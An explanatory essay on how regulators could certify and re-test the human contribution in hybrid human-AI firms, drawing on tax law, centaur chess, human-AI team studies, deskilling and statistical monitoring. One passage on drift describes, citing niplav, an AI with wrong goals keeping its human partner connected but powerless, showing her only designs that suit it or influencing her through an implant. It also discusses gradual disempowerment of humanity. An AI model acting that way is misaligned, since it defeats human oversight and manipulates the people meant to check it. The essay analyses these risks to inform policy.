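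The EU now requires a more direct measure, a camera that watches the driver, according to Popa (2026) in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*. A camera can check where drivers look, which is better evidence of attention than what their hands are doing. But cameras make mistakes too. *Hyundai Cameras That Watch Drivers A Hazard, Suit Claims* (Capriel, 2026) describes a California lawsuit over systems that monitor drivers' faces and head positions. The drivers suing Hyundai claim that inaccurate readings set off loud alerts, switch off cruise control and even bring the car to a full stop. If they are right, the systems have been distracting drivers who were already paying attention.

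### Better tests and what they cost

Effort is a good measure for a rider, because the rule is meant to keep people active, but it is a poor one for Ruth. A camera above her desk could show that she looked at the drawings for an hour, but looking is another outward sign, and she may do her best thinking on the riverbank. A regulator should usually measure how her decisions affect the bridges. This takes more work, because quality tests need engineers to score the results, and removal tests need a large sample if she rarely intervenes.

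Testing in real use would stop a firm from preparing specially for an inspection. The EU's fuel meters test cars this way, but even this simple data was hard to gather at first. The Commission's analysis of cars registered in 2021 covered only 7.2% of them, and a few manufacturers supplied most of the data. The data also arrives only after people have bought the cars. A bridge regulator would likewise be reviewing last year's commissions, and would have to protect the clients' plans and the workers' privacy.

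The examiner should choose the cases secretly and at random. Suppose Ruth does real work on half of the firm's bridges and approves the rest without looking. If the examiner picks ten from a long list of finished bridges, the chance that they all come from the half she worked on is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰).

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to challenge. A firm that fails needs to see the evidence against it, but once it has seen the test cases, the examiner cannot safely use them again. The regulator could publish its criteria and some old cases in advance, keep the current ones secret, and disclose them to a firm that appeals. It would then need a steady supply of new cases, which are expensive if engineers have to invent dangerous bridges that look ordinary.

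### Substance over form

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. In the 1920s, Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned. Taking them directly would have meant paying tax on a dividend, so she set up a second company, moved the shares into it and closed it within days. She then received the shares as part of a corporate reorganisation, which the law taxed more lightly. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court ruled that she owed tax as if she had received a dividend, because the second company had no business purpose. Courts call this approach *substance over form*.

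Congress put a related doctrine into the US tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax.

The first condition would work well in a human-contribution rule. The regulator could ask whether Ruth's part changes the bridges in a way that matters to somebody, apart from its effect on the firm's status. Idle waiting, random lettering and the secret code would all fail this test, even if whoever wrote the rule had never thought of them.

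The second condition could disqualify real hybrids, because some may exist only for the tax advantage. In the earlier footbridge example, Ruth's firm costs more than an untaxed pure AI, so without the tax nobody would hire her. The rule is meant to change that, so disqualifying every firm that employs people because of the rule would defeat its purpose. The regulator should instead check whether each step gives the human a real part in the decision. Moving a ramp does, even if the firm pays Ruth to do it only because of the tax.

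This doctrine is still difficult to apply when the AI arranges the options. Ruth's choice among eight bridges changes something that matters, so the regulator would also have to examine how the AI presented the choice.

### Honest firms and vague rules

A doctrine broad enough to catch unforeseen tricks also makes it hard for firms to plan. The UK's undefined standard of "meaningful human involvement" has this problem. An honest firm cannot be sure how many designs Ruth must open or how often she must disagree. It may pay for records and reviews that don't improve the bridges, or decide that hiring her is too risky.

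Unclear rules may hurt an honest firm more than one whose human input is nominal. With the earlier invented prices, Ruth's firm charges 130 per bridge and the taxed pure AI price is 140, so an extra 10 per bridge in legal advice and mistaken fines would erase Ruth's advantage. The firm that pays somebody 2 to approve everything has costs of 102, so it could spend up to 38 per bridge on lawyers and fines before the pure AI became cheaper.

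People also complain about precise rules. The open letter on electric bicycles calls ZIV's numerical limits "arbitrary restrictions". ZIV's members make and sell these bicycles, but it wants tighter limits because it fears that machines resembling mopeds will cause all electric bicycles to lose their legal status. Honest firms may similarly prefer a strict test to a scandal over humans who contribute in name only, which could lead lawmakers to abolish the tax advantage.

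One compromise is a *safe harbour*, a set of conditions that guarantees approval. A firm might qualify if its human changes at least 10% of the material choices in a secret sample and the changes do not make the bridges worse. The regulator would then use the substance-over-form doctrine only against arrangements with no function except to pass the test, such as the secret code. Firms would have a reason to aim for exactly 10%, so the regulator should choose a threshold it would accept from every firm.

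Tax authorities also offer advance rulings, in which an official says how the law applies to a plan before anyone carries it out. Ruth's firm could describe its system and get a ruling that holds until the system changes. A firm could submit many slightly different plans to find the least human input that would pass, so the regulator might charge for each ruling and limit the number.

Fines could also depend on what the firm knew. A firm that installs a needless code does so deliberately and can expect a fine. If a firm's AI has learned to draw the bridge it favours in sunshine and nobody noticed, the regulator could first order the firm to draw all eight bridges in the same weather, and fine the firm only if it refuses.

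## How the human part shrinks over time

An advance ruling describes Ruth's firm as it is on the day an official signs the ruling. The firm could keep every promise in its application for the next ten years and still end up with Ruth doing very little. This is drift, a gradual fall in the human's contribution after a regulator has approved a system. Unlike the secret code, drift can happen without anyone at the firm planning it.

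### Three stages and a thousand dollars

*Cyborg Periods*, a post by members of the ACS research group, divides the automation of any field into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so a team of both beats either alone. In the AI period, AI does about as well without people, whose contribution is "negligible to negative". Fields go through these stages at different times. Some may skip the cyborg period or pass through it very quickly, and others may never reach the AI period.

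A comment under the post suggests how to tell the stages apart. Suppose you have $1,000 to spend on a project and want the best result.

| Stage | Best way to spend $1,000 | The post's examples, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human period | All of it on human work | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
| Cyborg period | Some on each | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI period | All of it on AI | Chess, go, shogi |

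In the cyborg period, neither the human share nor the AI share should drop to zero even if its price changes about tenfold. This condition excludes people a firm keeps only because they cost almost nothing. If Tom charges 2 to catch a spelling mistake on each drawing, he may be worth hiring, but if he charged 20, the firm would buy a spelling checker.

The test compares spending the next dollar on Ruth with spending it on computing, so she can fail it while still improving the bridges. Her work has entered the AI period if the firm would improve them more by spending her fee on computing. Before then, a human-contribution rule makes little difference, because firms hire her anyway. By the time the rule matters, every firm it covers has a reason to spend less on her.

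The comment argues that a person can make a team worse even though the AI could always ignore her, because somebody has to decide when to listen to her. This is hard if her advice is worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases. Suppose Ruth objects to 1,000 designs and is right about one. If the firm builds a filter that accepts 90% of good objections and only 1% of bad ones, it will accept on average 0.9 good objections and about 10 bad ones. Ruth then helps only if the benefit from accepting a good objection is more than 11 times the harm from accepting a bad one. That is easily true if she prevents a collapse, but probably not if she is choosing handrails.

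### Four causes of drift

The simplest cause is that the AI improves while Ruth's brain does not. niplav points out that the AI is the bottleneck in a merged system as long as it is weaker than the person. Once it passes her in most of the skills the task needs, she becomes the bottleneck, and its ideas may also get harder to translate into concepts she can use. If a bridge takes the AI 20 hours and Ruth 5, cutting her out would make the firm 1.25 times as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it needs 2 hours and she still needs 5, so cutting her out would make the firm 3.5 times as fast. The firm then has more reason to remove her, even though her work hasn't changed. Hanson and Shulman expected the human part to lose out for much the same reason.

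Skills also fade without practice. An engineer who has approved designs for five years without drawing any may no longer notice what is wrong with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms and individuals stop investing in a skill when they expect AI to take it over, which can be years before it does. The skill can then be lost without anyone forgetting it. If Ruth's firm stops training junior engineers, it will have nobody to replace her when she retires and will have to rely on the AI, even if it would have preferred a person.

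Competition favours firms that rely less on slow human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be outcompeted by those that hand control to AI, partly because human labour is subject to payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. A human-contribution rule could offset AI's advantage, but hybrids would still compete with each other. If the rule requires at least a 10% human contribution, a firm whose engineers contribute 30% may lose clients to one whose engineers contribute 11%.

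The last cause is an AI with the wrong goals. niplav argues that if such an AI pursues its goals as far as it can, it has a reason to remove any human who could change its actions. Merging with it would then protect people only if it was already safe. Under a human-contribution rule, the AI would need Ruth for the firm's licence, so it would do better to keep her connected but unable to change its actions. It could show her only designs that suited its goals. If her implant can also send signals into her brain, niplav warns, the AI might influence her directly. This argument assumes an AI that maximises something, and real systems may not behave that way. The other three causes apply even if the AI is well-behaved.

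They also reinforce one another. As the AI gets faster, waiting for Ruth holds up more work, so the firm asks her for less. She then gets less practice, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

### From one firm to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues think the same process could disempower humanity without any sudden takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so they benefit from keeping people healthy, educated and fairly content. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for more than a century.

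If AI does the work, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker. Workers cannot strike effectively if the employer doesn't need them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. People could still get richer, through shares or government payments, so rising incomes would not prove that they still had a say. The paper calls this *relative disempowerment*, as opposed to the absolute kind, in which people struggle to afford food or land.

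A human-contribution rule would try to preserve the second reason by making people legally necessary when technology no longer requires them. But Kulveit and colleagues share Bostrom's worry that those who profit from replacing people will use the money to change the law. The rule's floor could therefore drop from 10% to 5%, and Ruth's contribution could halve without her firm breaking the law. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They argue from incentives rather than measurements, and their argument depends heavily on how much of people's influence comes from being needed.

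### Twenty years of chess with engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines better than they are. Between 2005 and 2008, eight large "freestyle" tournaments let players use computers without restriction. The human-engine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines alone, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). Players said they had worked out where they were stronger than their program, even though it was superhuman overall.

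The results are less clear when the moves themselves are compared. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a 2013 chess program to rate the moves in 850 performances from those tournaments and in about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. The centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they played the program's top-rated move, but did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the size of their errors.

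Since then, the best evidence has come from correspondence chess, in which players have days or weeks for each move and may generally use engines. The next table shows how often games in the world championship final ended in a draw, according to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

| Final | Years | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | 67.6% |
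| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

Glickman (2025) estimates in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that about 95% of games between top-rated players end in draws. He examined 149,731 games between closely matched opponents and found that draws became more likely as the players' ratings rose. He says this is mainly because top players use powerful engines, and when both sides play nearly perfect moves, neither can gain a meaningful advantage.

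The drop in the 32nd final is misleading. Jon Edwards of the United States won it with two victories and 14 draws. One opponent apparently entered the wrong move by mistake, and another seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. One of the other 120 games ended in an ordinary win, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

The 33rd World Correspondence Chess Championship final, which ended in August 2025, produced 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins followed the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, according to the International Correspondence Chess Federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). The ten players who beat him this way drew all their other games and shared the title. In an ablation test of the human's contribution, Dronov's engine would have played on alone. Here his play stopped because the rules require a living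 player, so the results cannot show whether his engine would have drawn those ten games without him.

Edwards believes that people still had something to add when he won. He says in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) that he checked his new opening moves and long manoeuvres by computer, but that they were "human inspired and directed". In one earlier game, he reached a position in which a published guide recommended castling. Engines of the time rated that line highly because it left White a pawn ahead, although Black could block the position and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

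He is gloomier about the newer engines, which use neural networks. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that the main human hope may now be slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final and spent 37 moves forcing one pawn forward. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

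Readers of *Cyborg Periods* disagreed about whether chess belongs in the AI period. One pointed out that a person with an engine cannot be worse than the engine, because the person can always play the engine's move. Another replied that the human contribution is then negligible, and guessed that spending $1 million on computing would add more than a top human does. These views are partly compatible, because a player who always copies the engine plays exactly as well as it does but is only a nominal human.

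Draws cannot show whether the humans contribute, because both sides have a human and an engine. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many players suspect, even a brilliant person could not improve on the result. A better test would enter some engines without humans in the same tournaments and give them extra computing worth as much as a player's time. The budget test makes this comparison.

### Do teams beat their better half?

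Researchers have run that kind of comparison in other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to gain when the human was better and to lose when the AI was. Teams also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. But the pattern suggests how drift could happen, because once an AI overtakes its human partner, including the human could start to hurt the results instead of improving them.

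*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on 1,886 questions covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. The model answered each question 20 times, and the study used its most common answer. More than 420 people recruited online also answered, three to five per question, and rated their confidence. Software then chose between the model's answer and the human majority's for each question, depending on how confident each was. The study set the software's rules on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest, leaving out one set that was too easy for the model.

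On the 952 test questions, the humans got 49.9% right, the AI 68.9% and the best combination of the two 69.3%. Adding the humans therefore gained about four correct answers. The possible gain was larger, because the humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, or about 85. The software could not identify these questions because the model's confidence was often as high when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

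The researchers also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could easily be chance. A regulator might see the higher score as evidence that these people were contributing more, when many of them were just copying the AI's correct answers more often.

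In another version, the AI split each question into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on a set of questions about long texts. It didn't help with detecting deception, because the AI broke down the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and never asked anyone whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. A firm that lets its AI decide which questions reach Ruth could lose her best contributions in the same way.

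Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was far too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points. Their participants also weren't experts, and Ruth would presumably catch more errors in a bridge than a layperson would. But GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, which make fewer errors for anyone to catch.

### Colonoscopies after the AI arrived

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from four hospitals and clinics in Poland. In late 2021 they introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies, and then used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one growth that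 may turn into cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the researchers suspect that they had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. If they are right, a human-contribution rule could miss this kind of reliance, because the doctors' formal role had not changed and a log of their examinations without AI would have shown them working alone.

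But this was an observational study, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired. The detection rate with the AI was 25.3%, also lower than the doctors' rate before they had it. This supports the critics, because lost skill alone would not obviously make a doctor with an AI worse than the same doctor had been without one. Different patients or a heavier workload could lower the detection rate both with and without the AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for a year and then test all of them without it.

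### Amplification and delegation

In chess, the engines overtook people who were playing as well as ever, while in the Polish colonoscopy case the doctors may have got worse. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes measures that can separate these two kinds of drift. It uses *amplification* for cases where a team beats both of its members and the human keeps her skills, and *delegation* for cases where she hands over her thinking and her skills decline.

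Let *Q*(H) be the human's performance alone, *Q*(A) the AI's alone and *Q*(HA) the team's. The main measures are:

*amplification index* = [*Q*(HA) − max(*Q*(H), *Q*(A))] / max(*Q*(H), *Q*(A))

*human reliance index* = [*Q*(HA) − *Q*(A)] / *Q*(HA)

*drift rate* = change in *Q*(H) / time between tests

In their example, a person diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, an AI 80% and the two together 92%. The amplification index is (0.92 − 0.80)/0.80 = 0.15, so the team does 15% better than the AI alone. The human reliance index is 0.12/0.92, or about 0.13. This index equals the credit Ruth gets from a removal test divided by the team's score.

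The drift rate captures what a removal test misses because measuring it requires testing the person without the AI. The next table shows why this matters, using invented scores.

| | AI alone | Ruth alone | Together | Human reliance index | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 50 | 88 | 9.1% | |
| Year 5, if the AI improves | 95 | 50 | 96 | 1.0% | 0 |
| Year 5, if Ruth loses skill | 80 | 40 | 82 | 2.4% | −2.5 a year |

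Ruth's contribution nearly vanishes either way. If she has lost skill, the firm could restore some of it by having her design a few bridges by herself each year, but practice will not help much if the AI has simply overtaken her.

Di Santi and Florida tested the measures in a simulation of 1,000 workers with six skills each. The workers learned about 48 times as fast from tasks they did themselves as from tasks they gave to the AI, and relying on the AI could also weaken their skills. In one typical setting, workers who never used the AI scored 26.5% below it, those who used it half the time scored 2.8% below it, and those who always used it matched it exactly. None of the 2,640 further combinations of settings produced a human-AI team that beat its better member.

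This result follows from how they built the model. When a worker used the AI, the simulation recorded the AI's score and ignored the worker's. A team's result was therefore an average of human scores and AI scores, and an average cannot be higher than the higher of the two. They then changed the rule so that the worker's skill added something to the AI's output:

*assisted score* = *Q*(A) + *α* × *Q*(H) × *Q*(A)

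Here *α* sets how much the two gain from working together. With this term, 556 of 1,215 runs beat the better member. None did when the AI's reliability was 0.9, the highest level tested, because there was too little room for improvement. The researchers chose *α*, so the simulation cannot establish whether it is positive for real people and AI systems. But it shows that maintaining Ruth's skills is not enough if the firm's process gives them no way to affect the bridge.

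The drift rate was less useful in the simulation than in the table above. Workers who always used the AI ended with almost no skill, yet their average rate was only −0.0004, well within the random variation between runs. This is likely because the researchers calculated the rate near the end, when the workers had little skill left to lose. A regulator who first tested Ruth in year ten could make the same mistake and conclude that she was stable.

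### Human input to research in late 2026

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about how much people still contribute to advanced technical work. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). In November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention" (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

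DeepMind's figure and the three computer scientists' account can both be true because they describe different things. The figure shows how often a person took part, but not how much that person did. An engineer who tells the AI to try again counts as steering, and so does one who redesigns the whole program. The computer scientists were describing where the ideas came from, and a team could steer 88% of its changes while contributing almost none of the ideas.

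The cases also differ because DeepMind's figure covers a large company's everyday work, where code has to fit systems and preferences that nobody has fully written down, while the paper is a single result on a problem that people had stated precisely long before. AI may need less human help when the question is already clear. Neither report shows a trend by itself, and DeepMind would have to publish the same figure again next year before anyone could tell whether the 88% was falling.

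Whether the paper would satisfy a human-contribution rule depends on how the rule defines contribution. The authors checked the proof, so they had authority over what they published, and their simplifications changed the text. But by their own account, they would fail a rule that required humans to supply the main ideas.

### Moving up to the goals

Optimists can answer that people will move to a different part of the work instead of becoming vestigial. Ruth may stop ranking bridges and start deciding what the town's bridges are for. The comment that proposed the budget test allows for this. It says that people who supply preferences and feedback would remain very valuable even in the AI period if the AI were well aligned, but it expresses uncertainty about whether to call such a period a cyborg period or an AI period.

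The budget test cannot settle this because it measures how to get the best result, and someone first has to define "best". An engine can find a better chess move than Edwards because the rules define winning, but no rule defines how many trees a ramp is worth. An AI might predict Ruth's answer perfectly, but the judgment it predicted would still be hers.

Correspondence chess is a discouraging precedent. Players left calculation to the engines and concentrated on planning, and then the engines improved at planning. People are less likely to be displaced in this way from choosing goals, but their part can still shrink for other reasons. For example, a firm whose owner wants to protect trees will build more expensive bridges than one whose owner doesn't, so people can lose to competitors because of their goals as well as their slowness.

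Fading skills may matter even more. niplav doubts that the brain clearly separates its final goals from its views on how to reach them. If that doubt is right, people partly discover what they want by doing the work. Ruth learned by walking the site that the ramp belonged on the south bank. If she spends ten years in an office writing one page of goals a year, she may never learn that such a choice exists, and the AI will make it for her.

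The move would also involve far fewer people. A town needs only a few people to say what it wants from its bridges, and everyone else would lose the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues think has kept institutions serving people's interests. Even those few would contribute in name only if the AI drafted their goals and they signed whatever it sent.

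## Certifying a hybrid and testing it again

A regulator can tell that Ruth's part has shrunk only by comparing it with an earlier measurement. The firm's first certificate should therefore include test results that later inspectors can compare with their own.

### One procedure

The examiner should start with the easiest checks. If Ruth's link could carry nothing, or she signed 3,000 designs in a day, the examiner rejects the application without looking at any bridges. Next, the examiner reads the decision records for a random sample of commissions to see what she opened and changed. Third, the examiner runs a removal (ablation) test on secretly chosen commissions. If the firm passes, the examiner can use a credit-sharing method such as the Shapley value to calculate its tax reduction.

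| What the human does | First step that catches it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a screen that sends nothing | Limits on bandwidth and time | The human's maximum contribution is zero |
| Signs 3,000 designs a day | Limits on bandwidth and time | Nobody could read that fast |
| Approves everything without opening a file | Decision record | The log shows no files opened |
| Opens every file, then approves everything | Removal test | A constant "yes" produces the same bridges |
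| Rolls a die | Removal test | Another die does just as well |
| Chooses only the lettering | Removal test | No material feature changes |
| Types in a secret code | Removal test | A stranger with the code gets the same bridges |
| Picks whichever design the AI drew in sunshine | None | The human makes a real choice that changes the bridge |
| Passes on the choices of a second AI | None | The choices are sensible and change the bridge |

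The last two need extra tests. The examiner can catch the first of these by redrawing the designs in different weather. For the second, the examiner could watch Tom work in a room without his phone, though this would show only whether he can choose a bridge without it, not whether he normally does.

The procedure also fails some people whose contributions matter. The Ruth who rejects one bridge design in a thousand will probably fail the removal test unless the examiner plants dangerous designs, and the owner abroad will fail unless the law credits standing instructions.

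Adding steps catches more nominal humans but also fails more real hybrids. Suppose each of the three steps catches 54% of nominal humans and wrongly fails 1.7% of real hybrids. If their errors were independent, the three together would catch 90% and wrongly fail 5%. In practice the errors overlap, because a person who relays a second AI's choices passes all three for the same reason.

### Who pays for mistakes

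With those overall rates, here is what would happen to 1,000 systems, 200 of which have nominal humans. The numbers are invented.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal human | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Real hybrid | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

About 18% of the systems that fail are real hybrids. This share depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only 20 of the 1,000 systems had nominal humans, the same procedure would fail 18 of those and 49 real hybrids, so nearly three-quarters of the systems that fail would be real hybrids.

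The regulator could retest every firm that fails and reject only those that fail twice. If the errors were independent, only 2 real hybrids would fail both times, but the number of nominal humans who pass would rise from 20 to 38. However, if Ruth failed because she rarely intervenes, she will probably fail the same test again. An appeal should therefore use a different test, such as planted designs.

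A wrongful failure hurts the firm, and Ruth may lose her job. A wrongful pass mostly hurts honest hybrids, because nominal firms can undercut them. In the earlier example, a nominal firm can sell a bridge for 102, while Ruth's firm needs 130. The public wanted the rule, so it seems fair for the public to bear much of the cost of wrongful failures. A firm could keep its tax status during an appeal and repay the tax with interest if it loses. It should also pay a deposit, so that nominal firms don't appeal just to delay the bill. To catch wrongful passes, the regulator could re-examine some certified firms at random and collect several years of back tax from any that turn out to be nominal.

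This leniency would be dangerous if the human is there to keep people safe. If the person supervising the lifting bridge fails, somebody else should take over while the appeal continues.

### Telling decline from bad luck

Suppose Ruth changed 30% of the material choices in her first test, and chance alone moves the result by about 5 percentage points from one test to the next (one standard deviation). If she changes 24% of them a year later, the drop could be due to drift or chance.

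The simplest tool is a *control chart*, which plots each result against limits, usually three standard deviations from the original level. Here the lower limit is 15%. This catches a sudden collapse but is slow to notice a gradual decline. A *cumulative sum* chart adds up small shortfalls instead:

*C* = max(0, previous *C* − *y* − *k*)

Here *y* is how far the new result is above the original level, in standard deviations, so a shortfall makes it negative. The constant *k* stops ordinary variation from building up in *C*. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting *k* at half the shift you want to catch quickly, so for a fall of one standard deviation *k* is 0.5. The regulator investigates when *C* passes an alarm level, here 5.

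| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result (%) | 31 | 27 | 24 | 26 | 22 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 21 |
| *C* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

None of these invented results comes near the 15% limit, but the cumulative chart raises an alarm at the ninth test.

SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that a chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 465 tests and detects a fall of one standard deviation after about 10 tests. Starting *C* at half the alarm level reduces the detection time to about 6 tests, with a false alarm about every 430 tests. This starting value would suit a firm that has just regained its licence after failing.

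Ten tests take ten years if the regulator tests annually, but less than a year if it tests monthly. Ruth's firm designs only 50 bridges a year, which is too few for a large test every month. A *sequential probability ratio test* suits the firm better because the regulator can update the score after every bridge. The test compares two possibilities, for example that Ruth still changes 30% of bridges or now changes only 10%. The examiner reruns each design with a substitute input. If the design stays the same, the score rises by ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25. If it changes, the score falls by ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10.

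To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the risk of missing a real decline at 10%, the regulator raises an alarm when the score reaches about 2.89 and clears Ruth when it falls to about −2.25. Twelve unchanged bridges in a row would raise the alarm. If she has dropped to 10%, the test needs about 20 bridges on average, or about five months of work, provided the AI is repeatable. After clearing her, the regulator starts again from zero, and each new round brings another risk of a false alarm.

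Hospitals have had the same trouble separating decline from chance. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in 2000 over concern that more patients were dying. Newspapers reported that 80% of the last ten patients had died; five had died within 30 days of their transplant. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to 30-day deaths across all 371 of the hospital's transplants. At the end of the series, three tests showed a death rate above the 15% benchmark and four did not. The risk of a false alarm at some point in the series ranged from 0.2% to 28%, depending on the test.

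Poloniecki and colleagues point out that if investigators choose a test after seeing bad results, nobody can calculate its risk of a false alarm. A regulator should therefore publish its chart settings before the first inspection. Otherwise a firm that fails could reasonably complain that the regulator chose the test because the firm would fail it.

### A floor that stays put

The regulator also has to decide what to compare each result with. Suppose it renews a licence whenever the new result is at least 90% of the previous one. A firm that starts with a human contribution of 30% can fall to 27% in the first year and 24.3% in the second. After *n* years, its contribution can be as low as:

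*contribution* = 30% × 0.9ⁿ

Ruth's contribution falls to about 10.5% after ten years and 3.6% after twenty, and keeps shrinking towards zero, yet the firm passes every inspection. With a fixed contribution floor of 10%, the firm would fail in year 11.

Medical researchers call a similar process *bio-creep*. A trial may show that drug B is not unacceptably worse than drug A, and a later trial may show the same for drug C compared with drug B. Drug C could then be much worse than drug A, even though both B and C passed their trials. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the acceptable loss partly on the original trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo. The equivalent for Ruth is to compare every later result with both her first result and the original floor.

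The choice of comparison can change when a test raises an alarm by many years. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) examined deaths among older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. A sequential test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and what the investigators compared his patients' death rate with.

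A fixed number is not enough if the test changes. If an inspector starts counting handrail colour as a material feature, Ruth's score may rise without any change in her work. When the regulator replaces cases that firms have learned, it can introduce the new ones gradually and give some engineers both sets to check that the two sets are about equally hard.

If the floor is based on quality, Ruth could fall below it when the AI improves. Comparing her with the AI from the year of her certificate would avoid this, but it would eventually give her credit for correcting mistakes that no current AI makes. If the purpose is to keep people whom firms need, the regulator should compare her with the current AI and accept that some people will fail.

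### Hidden tests for airport screeners

Airports already plant test cases in ordinary work. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could go years without seeing one, and people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. Many X-ray machines therefore occasionally add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When screeners see a threat, they press a button, and the machine reveals whether it was a test.

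Under European Union rules (2015, since amended), the machine must give no warning of a test image and must store each screener's results for at least a year. X-ray screeners must recertify at least every three years through an image test and an evaluation of their on-the-job performance, and those who fail lose their authorisation. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners who miss too many test images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

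Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Scores on the images are therefore related to how well screeners detect real items, although screeners caught a larger share of the test images than of the smuggled items.

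Scoring one person reliably takes many images. Buser and colleagues define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when someone's job depends on the result, and reaching that level took 214 images on average.

The airport added test images to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a doctor who reviews 96 insurance claims a day would see 214 planted claims in about 77 working days. Ruth, with 50 bridges a year, would need nearly 150 years. Her examiner would have to give her a batch of imaginary commissions, and she would probably guess they were a test.

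Screeners' scores also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two effects. By the end, so many screeners scored close to the maximum that reaching a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images per screener in half a year, more than most of them saw. A regulator that reused its planted bridges could likewise mistake Ruth's familiarity with them for skill.

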